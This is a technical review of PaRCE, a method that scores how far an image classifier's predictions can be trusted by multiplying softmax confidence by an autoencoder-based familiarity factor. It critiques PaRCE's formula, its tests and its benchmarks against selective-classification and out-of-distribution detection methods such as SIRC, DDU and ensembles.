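PaRCE has no transfer classifier. It uses the model's own softmax score as the estimate of conditional correctness. For the other factor, Pohland and Tomlin run held-out familiar images through the autoencoder and fit a Gaussian to the losses of each class $c$, with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$. The score of a new image with loss $\ell$ is

$$\hat C(x) = \hat p_{\hat c} \sum_{c} \hat p_c \left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ell - 2\mu_c}{\sigma_c} - z\right)\right],$$

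where $\hat p_c$ is the softmax output for class $c$, $\hat c$ is the predicted class, $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and $z$ is an adjustable number. The square bracket estimates how likely the image is to be in-distribution if it belongs to class $c$, and the sum averages this over the classes. Suppose the softmax outputs are 0.9 for "30" and 0.1 for "80", and the brackets are 0.5 and 0.98. The sum is 0.45 + 0.098 = 0.548, and the score is 0.9 × 0.548 = 0.49.

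The weights in this average are questionable. They should be the probabilities of each class given the image alone, but Pohland and Tomlin point out that a softmax output estimates the class probabilities of an *in-distribution* image, which is why they need a second factor. For a 20 km/h sign, the sum doesn't include the true class.

To derive the bracket, they start from whether the new loss is among the lowest N% of the class's losses. If the losses are Gaussian, the cutoff is $\mu_c + z\sigma_c$, so 95% corresponds to a $z$ of about 1.64. For a known loss this is a yes-or-no question. To get a graded answer, they subtract the cutoff from the loss and compute the probability that the loss $L_c$ of a random familiar image is larger than the remainder:

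$$P\big(L_c > \ell - (\mu_c + z\sigma_c)\big) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ell - (\mu_c + z\sigma_c) - \mu_c}{\sigma_c}\right) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ell - 2\mu_c}{\sigma_c} - z\right).$$

The estimate includes the mean $\mu_c$ twice, in the cutoff and in the distribution of $L_c$, so it falls to one half at a loss of $2\mu_c + z\sigma_c$. This loss is normally far above both the mean and the cutoff.

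The example in the table uses $\mu = 0.010$, $\sigma = 0.002$ and $z = 0$, with the same mean and standard deviation for all classes. The last column uses a softmax score of 0.95.

| Loss | Standard deviations above the mean | Familiar images with a larger loss | In-distribution probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0 | 1 in 2 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 0.020 | 5 | 3 in 10 million | 0.50 | 0.48 |
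| 0.024 | 7 | 1 in a trillion | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A loss of 0.020 would be extraordinary for a familiar image, yet PaRCE considers the image as likely to be familiar as not. This leniency has one real advantage. The plain share of familiar images with a larger loss would halve familiar images' scores on average, as a share of distances can. Under the Gaussian assumption, PaRCE's estimate instead averages

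$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu/\sigma + z}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

which is 0.9998 in the example.

The extra mean causes trouble when classes differ. Suppose two classes both have a mean loss of 0.010, but their standard deviations are 0.002 and 0.001, and $z$ is −3. The halfway points are then 0.014 and 0.017, which are 2 and 7 standard deviations above the mean. PaRCE therefore tolerates much higher losses in the class whose losses vary less, although a high loss is more unusual there. No single value of $z$ removes this difference.

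Using one Gaussian per class is also an approximation, and it can make a familiar but intricate image look less familiar than an unfamiliar plain one. *ARES* (2022) found that the distribution of reconstruction errors among normal examples varies with their position in the space of codes. It therefore compares each example's error with those of its nearest neighbours.

### Matching the average score to the accuracy

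Pohland and Tomlin choose $z$, to the nearest 0.05, so that the average score on the held-out familiar images is as close as possible to the classifier's accuracy on them. Suppose the softmax score averages 0.98 but only 90% of the predictions are correct. The in-distribution factor must then average about 0.92. With the mean and standard deviation in the table, this requires a $z$ of about −3, which moves the halfway point from 0.020 to 0.014.

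The softmax scores are overconfident, but $z$ compensates by lowering the in-distribution probability, even though all of these held-out images come from the training distribution. This penalizes images that are hard to reconstruct, including ones the model reads correctly. Of two signs with a softmax score of 0.98, a misread one with an ordinary loss of 0.010 keeps a score of 0.96, while a correctly read one with a loss of 0.014 drops to 0.49. Temperature scaling would have lowered the softmax scores directly.

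The average score can also match the accuracy when the scores are far off, because their errors can cancel out. If half of the predictions score 0.99 and are right 80% of the time, and the other half score 0.81 and are always right, the average score and the accuracy are both 90%.

This way of choosing $z$ makes sense only when the softmax score is overconfident, because the in-distribution factor is always below 1 and so can only lower the average score. Some newer networks are underconfident. If the softmax score averages 0.80 and accuracy is 86%, for example, the average score is too low for every $z$. The search then favours the largest values, at which PaRCE treats almost every image as familiar and its score is just the softmax score. Developers who calibrate the softmax score first would also need another rule for choosing $z$.

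Pohland and Tomlin's companion paper on robot navigation, *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024), simply sets N to 95. With that value, a loss of 0.020 in the example gets an in-distribution probability of 0.95. That looks far too high, but a threshold can still separate familiar from unfamiliar images if the unfamiliar ones have large enough losses.

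### Tests on lunar, road and park images

Pohland and Tomlin tested PaRCE on three datasets, each with a different kind of unfamiliar input:

- **Lunar:** The classifier learned to recognize terrain in a simulated, uninhabited lunar landscape. The OOD images also contain astronauts and human-made structures. According to *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals* (2025), the five classes are smooth ground, bumpy ground, the edge of a crater, the inside of a crater, and ground near a hill.
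- **Speed signs:** The classifier learned seven German speed limits from 30 to 120 km/h, and the OOD images show 20 km/h signs.
- **Park:** The training images show forested and grassy parts of a park, and the OOD images show the surroundings of its pavilion.

They compared PaRCE with eleven methods, including softmax and temperature scaling. Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network on each run, and an ensemble of separately trained networks both combine several predictions. The energy score, ODIN, OpenMax and DICE adjust the classifier's outputs or inner activations to detect unfamiliar inputs. The last three methods were the Mahalanobis distance, the distance to the nearest training images, and KL-Matching, which compares an image's softmax output with the typical output for each class.

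The table gives AUROCs.

| Comparison | Lunar | Speed signs | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct vs OOD, PaRCE | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Correct vs misclassified, PaRCE | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| Correct vs misclassified, best rival | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

PaRCE outperformed the other methods most clearly on the lunar OOD images, where the next best method, the distance to the nearest training images, had an AUROC of 0.87. With a threshold that catches 95% of the OOD images, PaRCE would also reject 8% of the correctly classified images, compared with 37% for the nearest-image distance. Softmax would reject all the correctly classified images, because it gave many OOD images the highest possible score. In the park, PaRCE's advantage over the nearest-image distance was smaller. Its AUROC was 0.98 against 0.97, and it would reject 3% of the correctly classified images instead of 10%. The choice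 of $z$ seems to matter little for ranking the lunar images, since the version with N set to 95 had AUROCs of 0.99 against OOD images and 0.88 against misclassified ones.

PaRCE is much worse at finding errors on familiar inputs. On the park data, its AUROC of 0.58 is barely better than guessing. PaRCE multiplies the plain softmax score by the in-distribution factor, and on the lunar images this lowered the AUROC from 0.91 to 0.87. We would expect this if some familiar images are hard to reconstruct but easy to classify.

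The lunar test also doesn't quite measure competence. A classifier may correctly label smooth ground as smooth even when an astronaut is standing on it, but the test counts a high score for that image as a mistake. The 20 km/h signs don't have this problem, because every prediction on them is wrong.

Pohland and Tomlin also report how well each method separates misclassified images from OOD ones, but some of these figures are inconsistent. For softmax on the speed signs, they give an AUROC of 0.93 and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of 0.06. This distance is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two groups of scores, and a gap of 0.06 limits the AUROC to about 0.56, so the two numbers can't describe the same two groups. The AUROCs are almost identical to those for correct against OOD images, so they probably compare OOD images with all familiar images, most of which the classifier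 gets right. A competence score doesn't need to separate misclassified images from OOD ones anyway if the predictions on both are wrong.

### Why the 20 km/h sign looks familiar

On the speed signs, PaRCE's AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.94 are the same as plain softmax's. The formula may explain why. If the autoencoder reconstructs the 20 signs about as well as the familiar ones, the in-distribution factor would be close to 1 for both, leaving only the softmax score.

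There are good reasons to expect good copies. A 20 sign has the same round shape and red border as the others, its "0" appears on every familiar sign, and its "2" appears on the 120 signs. The loss also averages over the whole image. Suppose the "2" covers 5% of the pixels and the error there is five times the usual one. The average loss rises by only 20%, from 0.010 to 0.012. With $\sigma = 0.002$ and $z = 0$, the in-distribution probability is still above 0.9999. (Pohland and Tomlin's regional maps, which measure the loss separately for each part of an image, reduce this dilution.)

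Softmax happens to do well on these signs, so PaRCE does too. If the classifier had confidently misread the 20 signs as 30, PaRCE would still have given those predictions a high score, as long as the images were reconstructed well.

### Other unfamiliar images that autoencoders copy well

*Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (Denouden, Salay and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar result with handwritten digits. An autoencoder trained only on zeros was tested on all ten digits, and it reconstructed some of the other digits with a lower loss than at least 48% of new zeros. When the experiment was repeated with each digit as the familiar one, the best AUROC from reconstruction loss ranged from 0.999 for ones to 0.778 for eights. An autoencoder that can reconstruct eights may also be able to reconstruct parts of many other digits, since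 an eight has more strokes and curves than most.

If the code is too short, the autoencoder copies even familiar images badly, and if it is as long as the image, the autoencoder can learn to copy anything. When twos were the familiar digit, the AUROC was 0.900 with 4 numbers in the code and 0.652 with 798. PaRCE's encoder uses the classifier's architecture, so the length of its code depends on what suits classification, which may not suit detection.

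*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that an autoencoder can have a low loss on points far from its training data. A linear autoencoder with a code of $d$ numbers learns the $d$-dimensional plane that best fits the training data, and it copies any point to the nearest point on that plane. It therefore copies points already on the plane with zero loss, however far they are from the training examples. For example, if all the training points lie on the diagonal between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the autoencoder also copies (1000, 1000) perfectly. Networks of ReLU units can behave in the same way because they become linear far enough from the data, which also makes their softmax scores overconfident there.

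Bouman and Heskes also looked for such failures in an image autoencoder trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7. They searched the space of codes for points that decode to images the autoencoder copies well. One image they found resembled none of the three digits but had a loss of 0.014, while the lowest loss on any training image was 8.47. This shows that the failure can happen but not that it is common, because a camera is unlikely to produce an image that the decoder generated. The failures also depended on the digits chosen and the random starting weights, and they sometimes disappeared after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. Without examples of the unfamiliar inputs, developers can't judge whether a particular autoencoder will fail on them.

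A black image from a covered lens is a more ordinary case. Zhou (2022) points out in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* that an autoencoder without constant terms reproduces an all-zero input perfectly. The Mahalanobis distance often failed on black images too, so switching from Gaussians to reconstruction may not solve the problem.

Zhou gives two conditions under which the loss is a valid sign of unfamiliarity. The decoder must be good enough to rebuild familiar images, and the new image's code must lie among the codes of familiar images. If the second condition holds, the decoder produces a familiar-looking image, so an unfamiliar original differs from its copy. If it doesn't hold, the loss can be anything. Zhou therefore writes the probability of familiarity as another product:

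$$P(\text{familiar}) = P(\text{familiar} \mid \text{familiar code}) \times P(\text{familiar code}).$$

The reconstruction loss estimates only the first factor, and PaRCE has no separate estimate of the second.

Denouden and colleagues add something like the missing factor to the loss, namely the Mahalanobis distance between a new image's code and the average training code. In a comparison that used the code length best suited to the loss alone, the combined score had a higher AUROC for eight of the ten digits. It rose from 0.778 to 0.836 for the digit 8, but fell from 0.920 to 0.802 for the digit 5. Bouman and Heskes doubt that distances between codes always help, because an unfamiliar image can have a code close to those of familiar ones.

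Zhou's own fix forces the codes for familiar images into a small region, so that an unusual code stands out. It also reconstructs the classifier's feature vector instead of the pixels. A feature vector has far fewer details to copy, so a short code is enough. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and crops from Tiny ImageNet as the unfamiliar one, the false positive rate was 0.2% at a 95% true positive rate. But this fix loses the main advantage of working with pixels, because if a cat and a dog have the same feature vector, they also have the same reconstruction loss.

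These results explain why *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) advises against treating reconstruction error as a calibrated probability that an input is abnormal. PaRCE's formula turns the loss into a number between 0 and 1, but a badly chosen or overly capable autoencoder will still give an unfamiliar input a number close to 1, as if it were familiar.

### Altered images

Pohland and Tomlin's second set of tests used familiar scenes with altered image properties. They first measured each classifier's accuracy at 21 settings of seven properties. Blurring and sharpening often made little difference, so they dropped both and kept brightness, contrast, saturation, noise and pixelation. They then grouped the alterations by whether the resulting accuracy was high (at least 90%), medium (50% to 90%) or low (below 50%). The table gives the AUROC for separating these groups of images.

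| Comparison | Lunar | Speed signs | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| High vs medium, PaRCE | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| High vs medium, best rival | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| High vs low, PaRCE | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| High vs low, best rival | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Medium vs low, PaRCE | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Medium vs low, best rival | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

PaRCE was best in most of these comparisons, and by a wide margin in several. Its scores tended to be close to 1 for high accuracy, close to 0 for low accuracy, and in between for medium accuracy. On the speed signs, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.31 for separating high from low accuracy, and the distance to the nearest training images had an AUROC of 0.23. Both scored the badly damaged signs as more familiar than the mildly altered ones.

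The low-accuracy and high-accuracy groups still overlap a great deal. A threshold that rejects 95% of the low-accuracy images would also reject 74% of the high-accuracy images in the lunar set, 68% in the speed-sign set and 77% in the park set.

Some overlap is unavoidable because the images are grouped by how they were altered, not by whether each prediction is correct. Suppose the classifier is right on 95% of one group and 25% of the other. Even a perfect score, 1 for every correct prediction and 0 for every wrong one, would separate the two groups with an AUROC of only 0.85. The test therefore shows that PaRCE responds to damage that lowers average accuracy, but it doesn't show that PaRCE can identify which damaged images the classifier will get wrong.

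The published results also combine all five alterations, which may affect the loss in different ways. Noise should reliably raise the loss because an autoencoder can't fit random noise into a short code. Low contrast and heavy pixelation simplify an image, which may make it easier to reconstruct. Separate results for each alteration would show whether PaRCE handles both noisy and simplified images.

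### Missing comparisons

Pohland and Tomlin chose or created all three datasets themselves. They explain that the usual datasets for testing changes in distribution show animals, objects or digits, and that existing outdoor robot datasets would need adapting. This is a fair reason for a paper about robot navigation, but we can't compare PaRCE's results with the many published results on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. There also seem to be no independent tests. *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals* applies a reconstruction-based competence estimator to the lunar images and speed signs, but it does so to generate explanations for low scores, not to test PaRCE on new data.

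The choice of comparison methods leaves a larger gap. None of the eleven multiplies an estimate of conditional correctness by an estimate of familiarity. The tests omit the two methods most closely related to PaRCE, the ALICE score and Pohland and Tomlin's own score based on Gaussians. They also omit all other methods based on reconstruction, which Pohland and Tomlin say in the navigation paper needed too much memory.

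When PaRCE beats the Mahalanobis distance, the reason could be the reconstruction loss, the multiplication by the softmax score, or both. A direct test would keep the datasets and softmax score fixed and compare two versions of the familiarity factor, one using the reconstruction loss and the other using the Mahalanobis distance.

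## Is multiplying the two probabilities the best way to decide which predictions to trust?

The simplest use of a competence score is to decide whether to act on a prediction or decline to make one, which researchers call selective classification. A robot that declines may have to stop, take another picture or call a human. The best score for the decision depends on how disruptive this is compared with how harmful it would be to act on a wrong prediction.

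### Answering or declining

Suppose first that every input is familiar. A wrong answer costs 1, declining costs $d$, and a right answer costs nothing. If $\kappa(x)$ is the conditional correctness, answering has an expected cost of $1-\kappa(x)$, so the robot should decline whenever

$$1-\kappa(x) > d .$$

This is Chow's rule, which dates from 1957 work on character recognition. If misreading a sign is ten times as bad as calling a human, $d$ is 0.1 and the robot should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right.

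Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, extend the rule to robots that also meet OOD inputs. They treat every answer on an OOD input as a mistake. Let this mistake cost $k$, and let declining an OOD input cost nothing. With the base rate $b$ of familiar inputs and the two densities $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$, the expected costs at $x$ are proportional to

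$$\underbrace{b\,p_{\text{in}}(x)\,(1-\kappa(x)) + k\,(1-b)\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}_{\text{answering}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{d\,b\,p_{\text{in}}(x)}_{\text{declining}} .$$

Dividing both by $b\,p_{\text{in}}(x)$ gives the optimal rule, which is to decline when

$$\big(1-\kappa(x)\big) + w\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} > d, \qquad w = k\,\frac{1-b}{b}.$$

The rule adds a density ratio, weighted by $w$, to the risk of error. If there are no OOD inputs, $w$ is 0 and the rule reduces to Chow's rule. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) reach the same form in *SCOD*, starting instead from the requirement that the system accept a fixed share of familiar inputs.

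Softmax confidence alone can't replace this rule, even if it is perfectly calibrated on familiar inputs. Suppose a blurred sign is 90% likely to be a 20 and 10% likely to be a 30. A classifier trained without any 20s should give "30" a probability of 1, because 30 is the only one of its training classes that fits. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that when the unfamiliar inputs belong to an unseen class, it can therefore be best to reject predictions whose softmax score is too *high*.

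### When the product is optimal

The product of the two probabilities is the best possible score for deciding which predictions to trust if answers on OOD inputs are always wrong, all wrong answers are equally bad, and all refusals are equally bad. Under the first condition, the product of conditional correctness and in-distribution probability equals competence, the probability that the prediction is correct. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of $d$, the expected loss from answering is 1 minus the product, so the robot should decline when the product is below $1-d$.

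The second condition often fails. Calling a human about a familiar sign wastes the human's time if the robot would have read it correctly, but the human is there to handle signs the classifier has no class for. The table compares two signs, assuming that half of all inputs are familiar, every wrong answer has a loss of 1, and declining an OOD input has no loss. The weight $w$ is then 1. Lower values in the last column are better.

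| Input | Conditional correctness | In-distribution probability | Product | Risk plus density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred sign | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 + 0.00 = 0.40 |
| Clear but unusual sign | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.04 + 0.50 = 0.54 |

The product ranks the unusual sign above the blurred one, but the optimal rule reverses that order. Suppose the penalty for declining to answer is 0.5 when the sign is familiar. For the blurred sign, the average penalty is 0.40 for answering and 0.50 for declining, so the robot should answer. For the unusual sign, the average penalty is 0.36 for answering and 0.33 for declining, so the robot should decline. Declining has a lower average penalty here because there is a one-in-three chance that it carries no penalty.

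The disagreement is smaller at strict thresholds. With a little algebra, the condition that the product is below a threshold $t$ becomes

$$\big(1-\kappa(x)\big) + t\,\frac{1-b}{b}\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} > 1-t .$$

The product rule has the same form as the optimal rule, with the threshold $t$ in place of $k$. At a threshold of 0.95, it gives unfamiliarity almost the same weight as the optimal rule does when $k = 1$, so a cautious robot would lose little by using it in that case. But if answering about an unfamiliar object is ten times as bad as misreading a familiar one ($k = 10$), the product rule gives unfamiliarity about a tenth of the weight it should have.

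### SIRC and estimates of the optimal rule

The best-known method designed for both kinds of mistake is SIRC (softmax information retaining combination). Xia and Bouganis developed it in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) after finding that many OOD detectors are poor at catching errors on familiar inputs. They trained a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet classes and measured how well various scores separated its correct predictions from its misclassifications. The softmax score had an AUROC of 0.904, compared with 0.821 for the energy score, which many researchers use to detect OOD inputs.

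SIRC starts from the softmax score $S$ and uses a second score $F$ only when $F$ is unusually low. With its standard settings, the formula is

$$-(1-S)\left(1+e^{-(F-\mu+3\sigma)/\sigma}\right),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $F$ on familiar inputs. One choice for $F$ is the size of the feature vector. Another is the residual score, which falls as more of the feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training features. For a typical familiar input, the second bracket is 1.05, so the softmax ranking barely changes. If $F$ is five standard deviations below its mean, the bracket is 8.4, and a softmax score of 0.95 counts as a risk of 0.42 instead of 0.05.

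With the residual as $F$, SIRC was better at separating correct predictions from OOD images, raising the average AUROC across nine OOD image sets from 0.910 to 0.926. The AUROC for finding misclassifications fell by less than 0.002.

Xia and Bouganis also found that the plain product of the softmax score and the size of the feature vector makes correct and wrong predictions harder to tell apart at high softmax scores. The competence product can have the same fault, depending on its familiarity factor. If the factor is close to 1 for nearly all familiar inputs, multiplying by it hardly changes their ranking. But if it is a share of training distances, spread evenly from 0 to 1 across those inputs, a correctly read sign may score 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.10 while a doubtful one scores 0.60 × 0.9 = 0.54.

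SIRC has the opposite weakness because it multiplies the risk instead of adding to it. An input with a softmax score of 0.9999 still gets a risk of only 0.0008 when $F$ is five standard deviations too low. Under the optimal rule, a large density ratio alone is enough to make the system decline.

Narasimhan and colleagues therefore put existing scores directly into the optimal rule, using the softmax score for conditional correctness and one of SIRC's two feature scores in place of the density ratio. They tested this plug-in rule with ImageNet as the familiar set and eight sets of OOD images. With the residual score, it beat both softmax and SIRC on five sets and did worse than softmax on the other three. With the size of the feature vector, it did worse than softmax on all eight. So the optimal rule can do worse than ignoring familiarity if the estimate of the density ratio is bad.

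Franc and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from familiar examples and makes no assumption about the distributions is guaranteed to come close to the optimal rule, however many examples it has. This includes the competence product. Their method, POSCOD, also needs unlabeled inputs recorded while the classifier is in use, some familiar and some not. It trains a second classifier to distinguish this mixture from the training set and estimates the density ratio from that classifier's output.

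The performance measure averages the error rate on accepted familiar images and the share of OOD images accepted, over all threshold settings. On SSB-Hard, a set of classes closely related to ImageNet's, it was 17.5% for softmax and 6.4% for POSCOD. SIRC had 14.3% even when it used POSCOD's density ratio, so the form of the rule matters when the estimate is good. With ordinary OOD scores, the best weighted sum had 17.4% and the best version of SIRC had 17.0%. However, POSCOD's training mixture contained other images from the same OOD set it was tested on, so the results don't show how it would handle a kind of object that never appeared in the recordings.

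### One number or two?

The product of the two probabilities doesn't show whether an input is hard to classify or unlike the training data. For a road sign, a product of 0.57 can come from a conditional correctness of 0.6 and an in-distribution probability of 0.95, or from a conditional correctness of 0.95 and an in-distribution probability of 0.6. In the first case, the sign is familiar but hard to read, and driving closer may help. In the second, the sign is easy to read as one of the known signs but may not be one of them. If it isn't, driving closer won't help, because the model has no class for it.

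*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (DDU; Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) measures the two risks separately. It fits one Gaussian per class to a network's feature vectors and uses the resulting density to measure unfamiliarity. It uses the entropy of the softmax output to measure ambiguity between classes. DDU also changes the training so that different images are less likely to get the same feature vector. Spectral normalization limits how much each layer can stretch differences between inputs, and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, help preserve those differences.

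An experiment with handwritten digits, some of them deliberately ambiguous, showed why two numbers are needed. Photographs of clothing served as the out-of-distribution inputs. Softmax entropy separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones, but it could take any value on clothing. Feature density separated the clothing from the digits but did not separate clear digits from ambiguous ones.

Deciding whether to answer requires a rule for using both numbers, and without one, a system can end up ignoring one of them. In *probly* (2026), a software package for uncertainty estimation, DDU has no combined score by default, so selective prediction uses the softmax entropy alone and ignores the density.

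The obvious alternative is to set a threshold for each number and answer only if the input passes both. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, using the softmax score and a range of OOD scores. On a chart of the two scores, this rule accepts the inputs inside a rectangle, whereas the optimal boundary is a slanted line, which lets a very low risk of error make up for some unfamiliarity. The two thresholds also have to be chosen without knowing the OOD inputs. In one test, they set the thresholds using CIFAR-10 as the OOD set and then switched to handwritten digits. They measured the F1 score, which is high when most accepted inputs are familiar and correctly classified and most of the familiar inputs are among them. It was 24.4 with softmax alone and 26.0 with both scores. When they instead chose the best thresholds for the digits, it was 27.2 and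 31.9, so most of the apparent gain from using both scores depended on knowing the test set.

The main argument for the product is that it can be read as the probability that the prediction is correct. If its two factors are accurate, an engineer who raises the penalty for declining from 0.1 to 0.2 can lower the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8. A SIRC score of −0.42 isn't a probability, so the engineer would have to search for a new threshold on labeled data. Some versions of the product, including the ALICE score and PaRCE, also need no OOD examples. A system can use the product to decide whether to answer, and still record the two factors separately to decide what to do if it declines.

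### Ensembles and learned confidence

An ensemble trains several networks from different random starting points and averages their softmax outputs. The average gives a single confidence score and requires no OOD data. The entropy of the average splits into two parts:

$$\text{entropy of the average} = \text{average entropy} + \text{disagreement}.$$

Average entropy is high when each network spreads its probability across several classes, and disagreement is high when the networks each assign high probability to different classes. The averaged output can be the same in both cases, so a system has to record average entropy and disagreement separately to distinguish them.

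Ensembles also make fewer mistakes than single networks. In Mukhoti and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, averaging five networks raised accuracy from 80.3% to 82.8%. The ensemble and DDU detected OOD images about equally well. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and house numbers as the OOD set, the AUROC was 0.977 for the ensemble, 0.979 for DDU and 0.944 for a single network's softmax entropy. But an ensemble of five takes roughly five times the computation of a single network, which may be too much for a small robot.

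Other methods train a network to predict whether its own answer is correct. ConfidNet, from 2019, adds a part to the classifier that learns to predict the softmax output for the *true* class. If the sign is an 80 and the classifier gives "30" a score of 0.90 and "80" a score of 0.08, the target is 0.08. On a new image the true class is unknown, but a low prediction suggests an error. Such methods learn from the classifier's mistakes, so they have few examples to learn from if it has nearly memorized its training images. They also learn only about mistakes on familiar inputs, unless someone adds unfamiliar ones to the training data.

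### Independent comparisons

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), who were not promoting a method of their own, compared many of these approaches in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They used six image collections, including wildlife photographs, tissue samples and house numbers. They tested each score on ordinary test images, new varieties of known classes, images with added noise and other damage, and new classes.

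Their measure was AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all thresholds. For example, if five readings are sorted from highest score to lowest and the third and fifth are wrong, accepting them one by one gives error rates of 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, which average to an AURC of about 0.20. Lower is better, and AURC can fall either because the score ranks errors lower or because the classifier is more accurate.

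No method that Jaeger and colleagues tested beat simple softmax scores across the whole range. ConfidNet's AURC, multiplied by 1,000, was slightly better than softmax's on CIFAR-10 (5.3 against 5.6) but far worse on the wildlife photographs (143 against 62). The original ConfidNet paper reported that ConfidNet detected errors better than Monte Carlo dropout, and Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this. But training with dropout also made the classifier more accurate, which left fewer undetected errors overall.

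The table gives results, again multiplied by 1,000, for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. Both Gaussian versions of the competence score base their familiarity factor on the Mahalanobis distance.

| Test images | Softmax | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14 | 21 |
| New varieties of known classes | 70 | 158 |
| Damaged images | 69 | 83 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
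| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 255 | 222 |
| House numbers | 456 | 470 |

Using the distance improves the choice of which predictions to trust on some new classes but makes it worse everywhere else. We would expect this from a measure of familiarity, because a new variety of a known class is often unfamiliar but still easy to classify.

Jaeger and colleagues also found that some published comparisons may have underrated softmax because of rounding. At the usual 32-bit precision, many high softmax scores round to exactly 1, which loses their order. For the transformer trained on CIFAR-10, switching to 64 bits raised the AUROC for finding errors from 0.859 to 0.949. Rounding might also explain part of PaRCE's lead over softmax on the lunar images, many of which tied for the highest possible softmax score.

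*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that AURC doesn't always behave as intended and proposes a replacement, so small differences in AURC deserve little weight. Still, the general pattern has held up in later evaluations. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) summarizes them as showing that elaborate scores rarely outperform softmax-based ones at finding failures, and adds that no score was best in every setting of a medical imaging benchmark.

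Li, Sha and colleagues compared SIRC, the plug-in rule and double thresholds on the same networks. They mixed test images from familiar classes with images from new classes that were either similar to the familiar ones or clearly different. The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000, with every accepted OOD image counted as an error. SIRC and the plug-in rule use the residual score.

| Score | CIFAR-100, similar | CIFAR-100, different | ImageNet, similar | ImageNet, different |
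|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 203 | 368 | 241 | 98 |
| Mahalanobis | 340 | 465 | 252 | 99 |
| SIRC | 199 | 355 | 245 | 103 |
| Plug-in rule | 199 | 357 | 245 | 103 |
| Softmax and Mahalanobis, two thresholds | 202 | 355 | 226 | 77 |

SIRC and the plug-in rule are slightly better than softmax on CIFAR-100 and slightly worse on ImageNet. The last row has the best result on ImageNet, but it uses the best pair of thresholds for each test set, so it can't do worse than either score alone. It still shows that the Mahalanobis distance contains useful information that softmax lacks, at least for a system that can weigh the two correctly.

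Neither benchmark includes the competence product itself. The results for its factors suggest that it would do better than softmax where objects of unknown classes are common, and worse where objects of known classes appear in new conditions.

### Known objects in new surroundings

Müller, Radev and colleagues (2023) studied the second situation in *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization*. They used six collections of images, each divided into several domains. PACS, for example, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They trained nine kinds of classifier on all domains but one and tested them on the one left out, giving 32 tasks in total. For each of nine scores, they set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. They then measured how many images from the new domain passed and how much more accurate the classifier was on those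 than on the whole domain.

Each cell in the table gives the median gain in accuracy, in percentage points, followed by the median share of images accepted.

| Collection | Distance to nearest training images | Softmax | Mahalanobis | Gaussian mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 11 / 66% | 7 / 84% | 1 / 80% | 2 / 76% |
| OfficeHome | 8 / 82% | 8 / 84% | 1 / 91% | 0 / 92% |
| VLCS | 2 / 87% | 2 / 93% | 0 / 93% | 0 / 85% |
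| TerraIncognita | 32 / 37% | 4 / 85% | 5 / 62% | 7 / 56% |
| DomainNet | 4 / 85% | 3 / 94% | −1 / 92% | −1 / 93% |
| SVIRO | 4 / 28% | 4 / 60% | 2 / 20% | 3 / 20% |

The two Gaussian scores barely improve accuracy on most collections. On SVIRO, a collection of car-interior images, the Mahalanobis distance rejects four fifths of the images, and accuracy on the rest is only 2 points higher than on the full set. In a task with these figures, the classifier would be only 2.5 points less accurate on the rejected images than on the accepted ones, so nearly all the rejected images would be unfamiliar in ways that did not cause errors. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Scores based on unfamiliar features were unreliable, and the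 paper suggests that successful runs can also look unfamiliar.

Familiarity can be very useful with a better measure, though. TerraIncognita contains wildlife photographs from cameras in different places, and classifiers do much worse at a new location. Selecting images by their distance to the nearest training images raised accuracy there by 32 points, compared with 4 for softmax, but kept only 37% of the images. Accuracy on those images was still 8 points lower than on familiar ones.

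Müller and colleagues also mixed in images of unknown classes, up to a quarter of the total. Scores based on features then outperformed those based on the classifier's outputs by a wider margin. ViM, which combines the residual with the logits, performed best.

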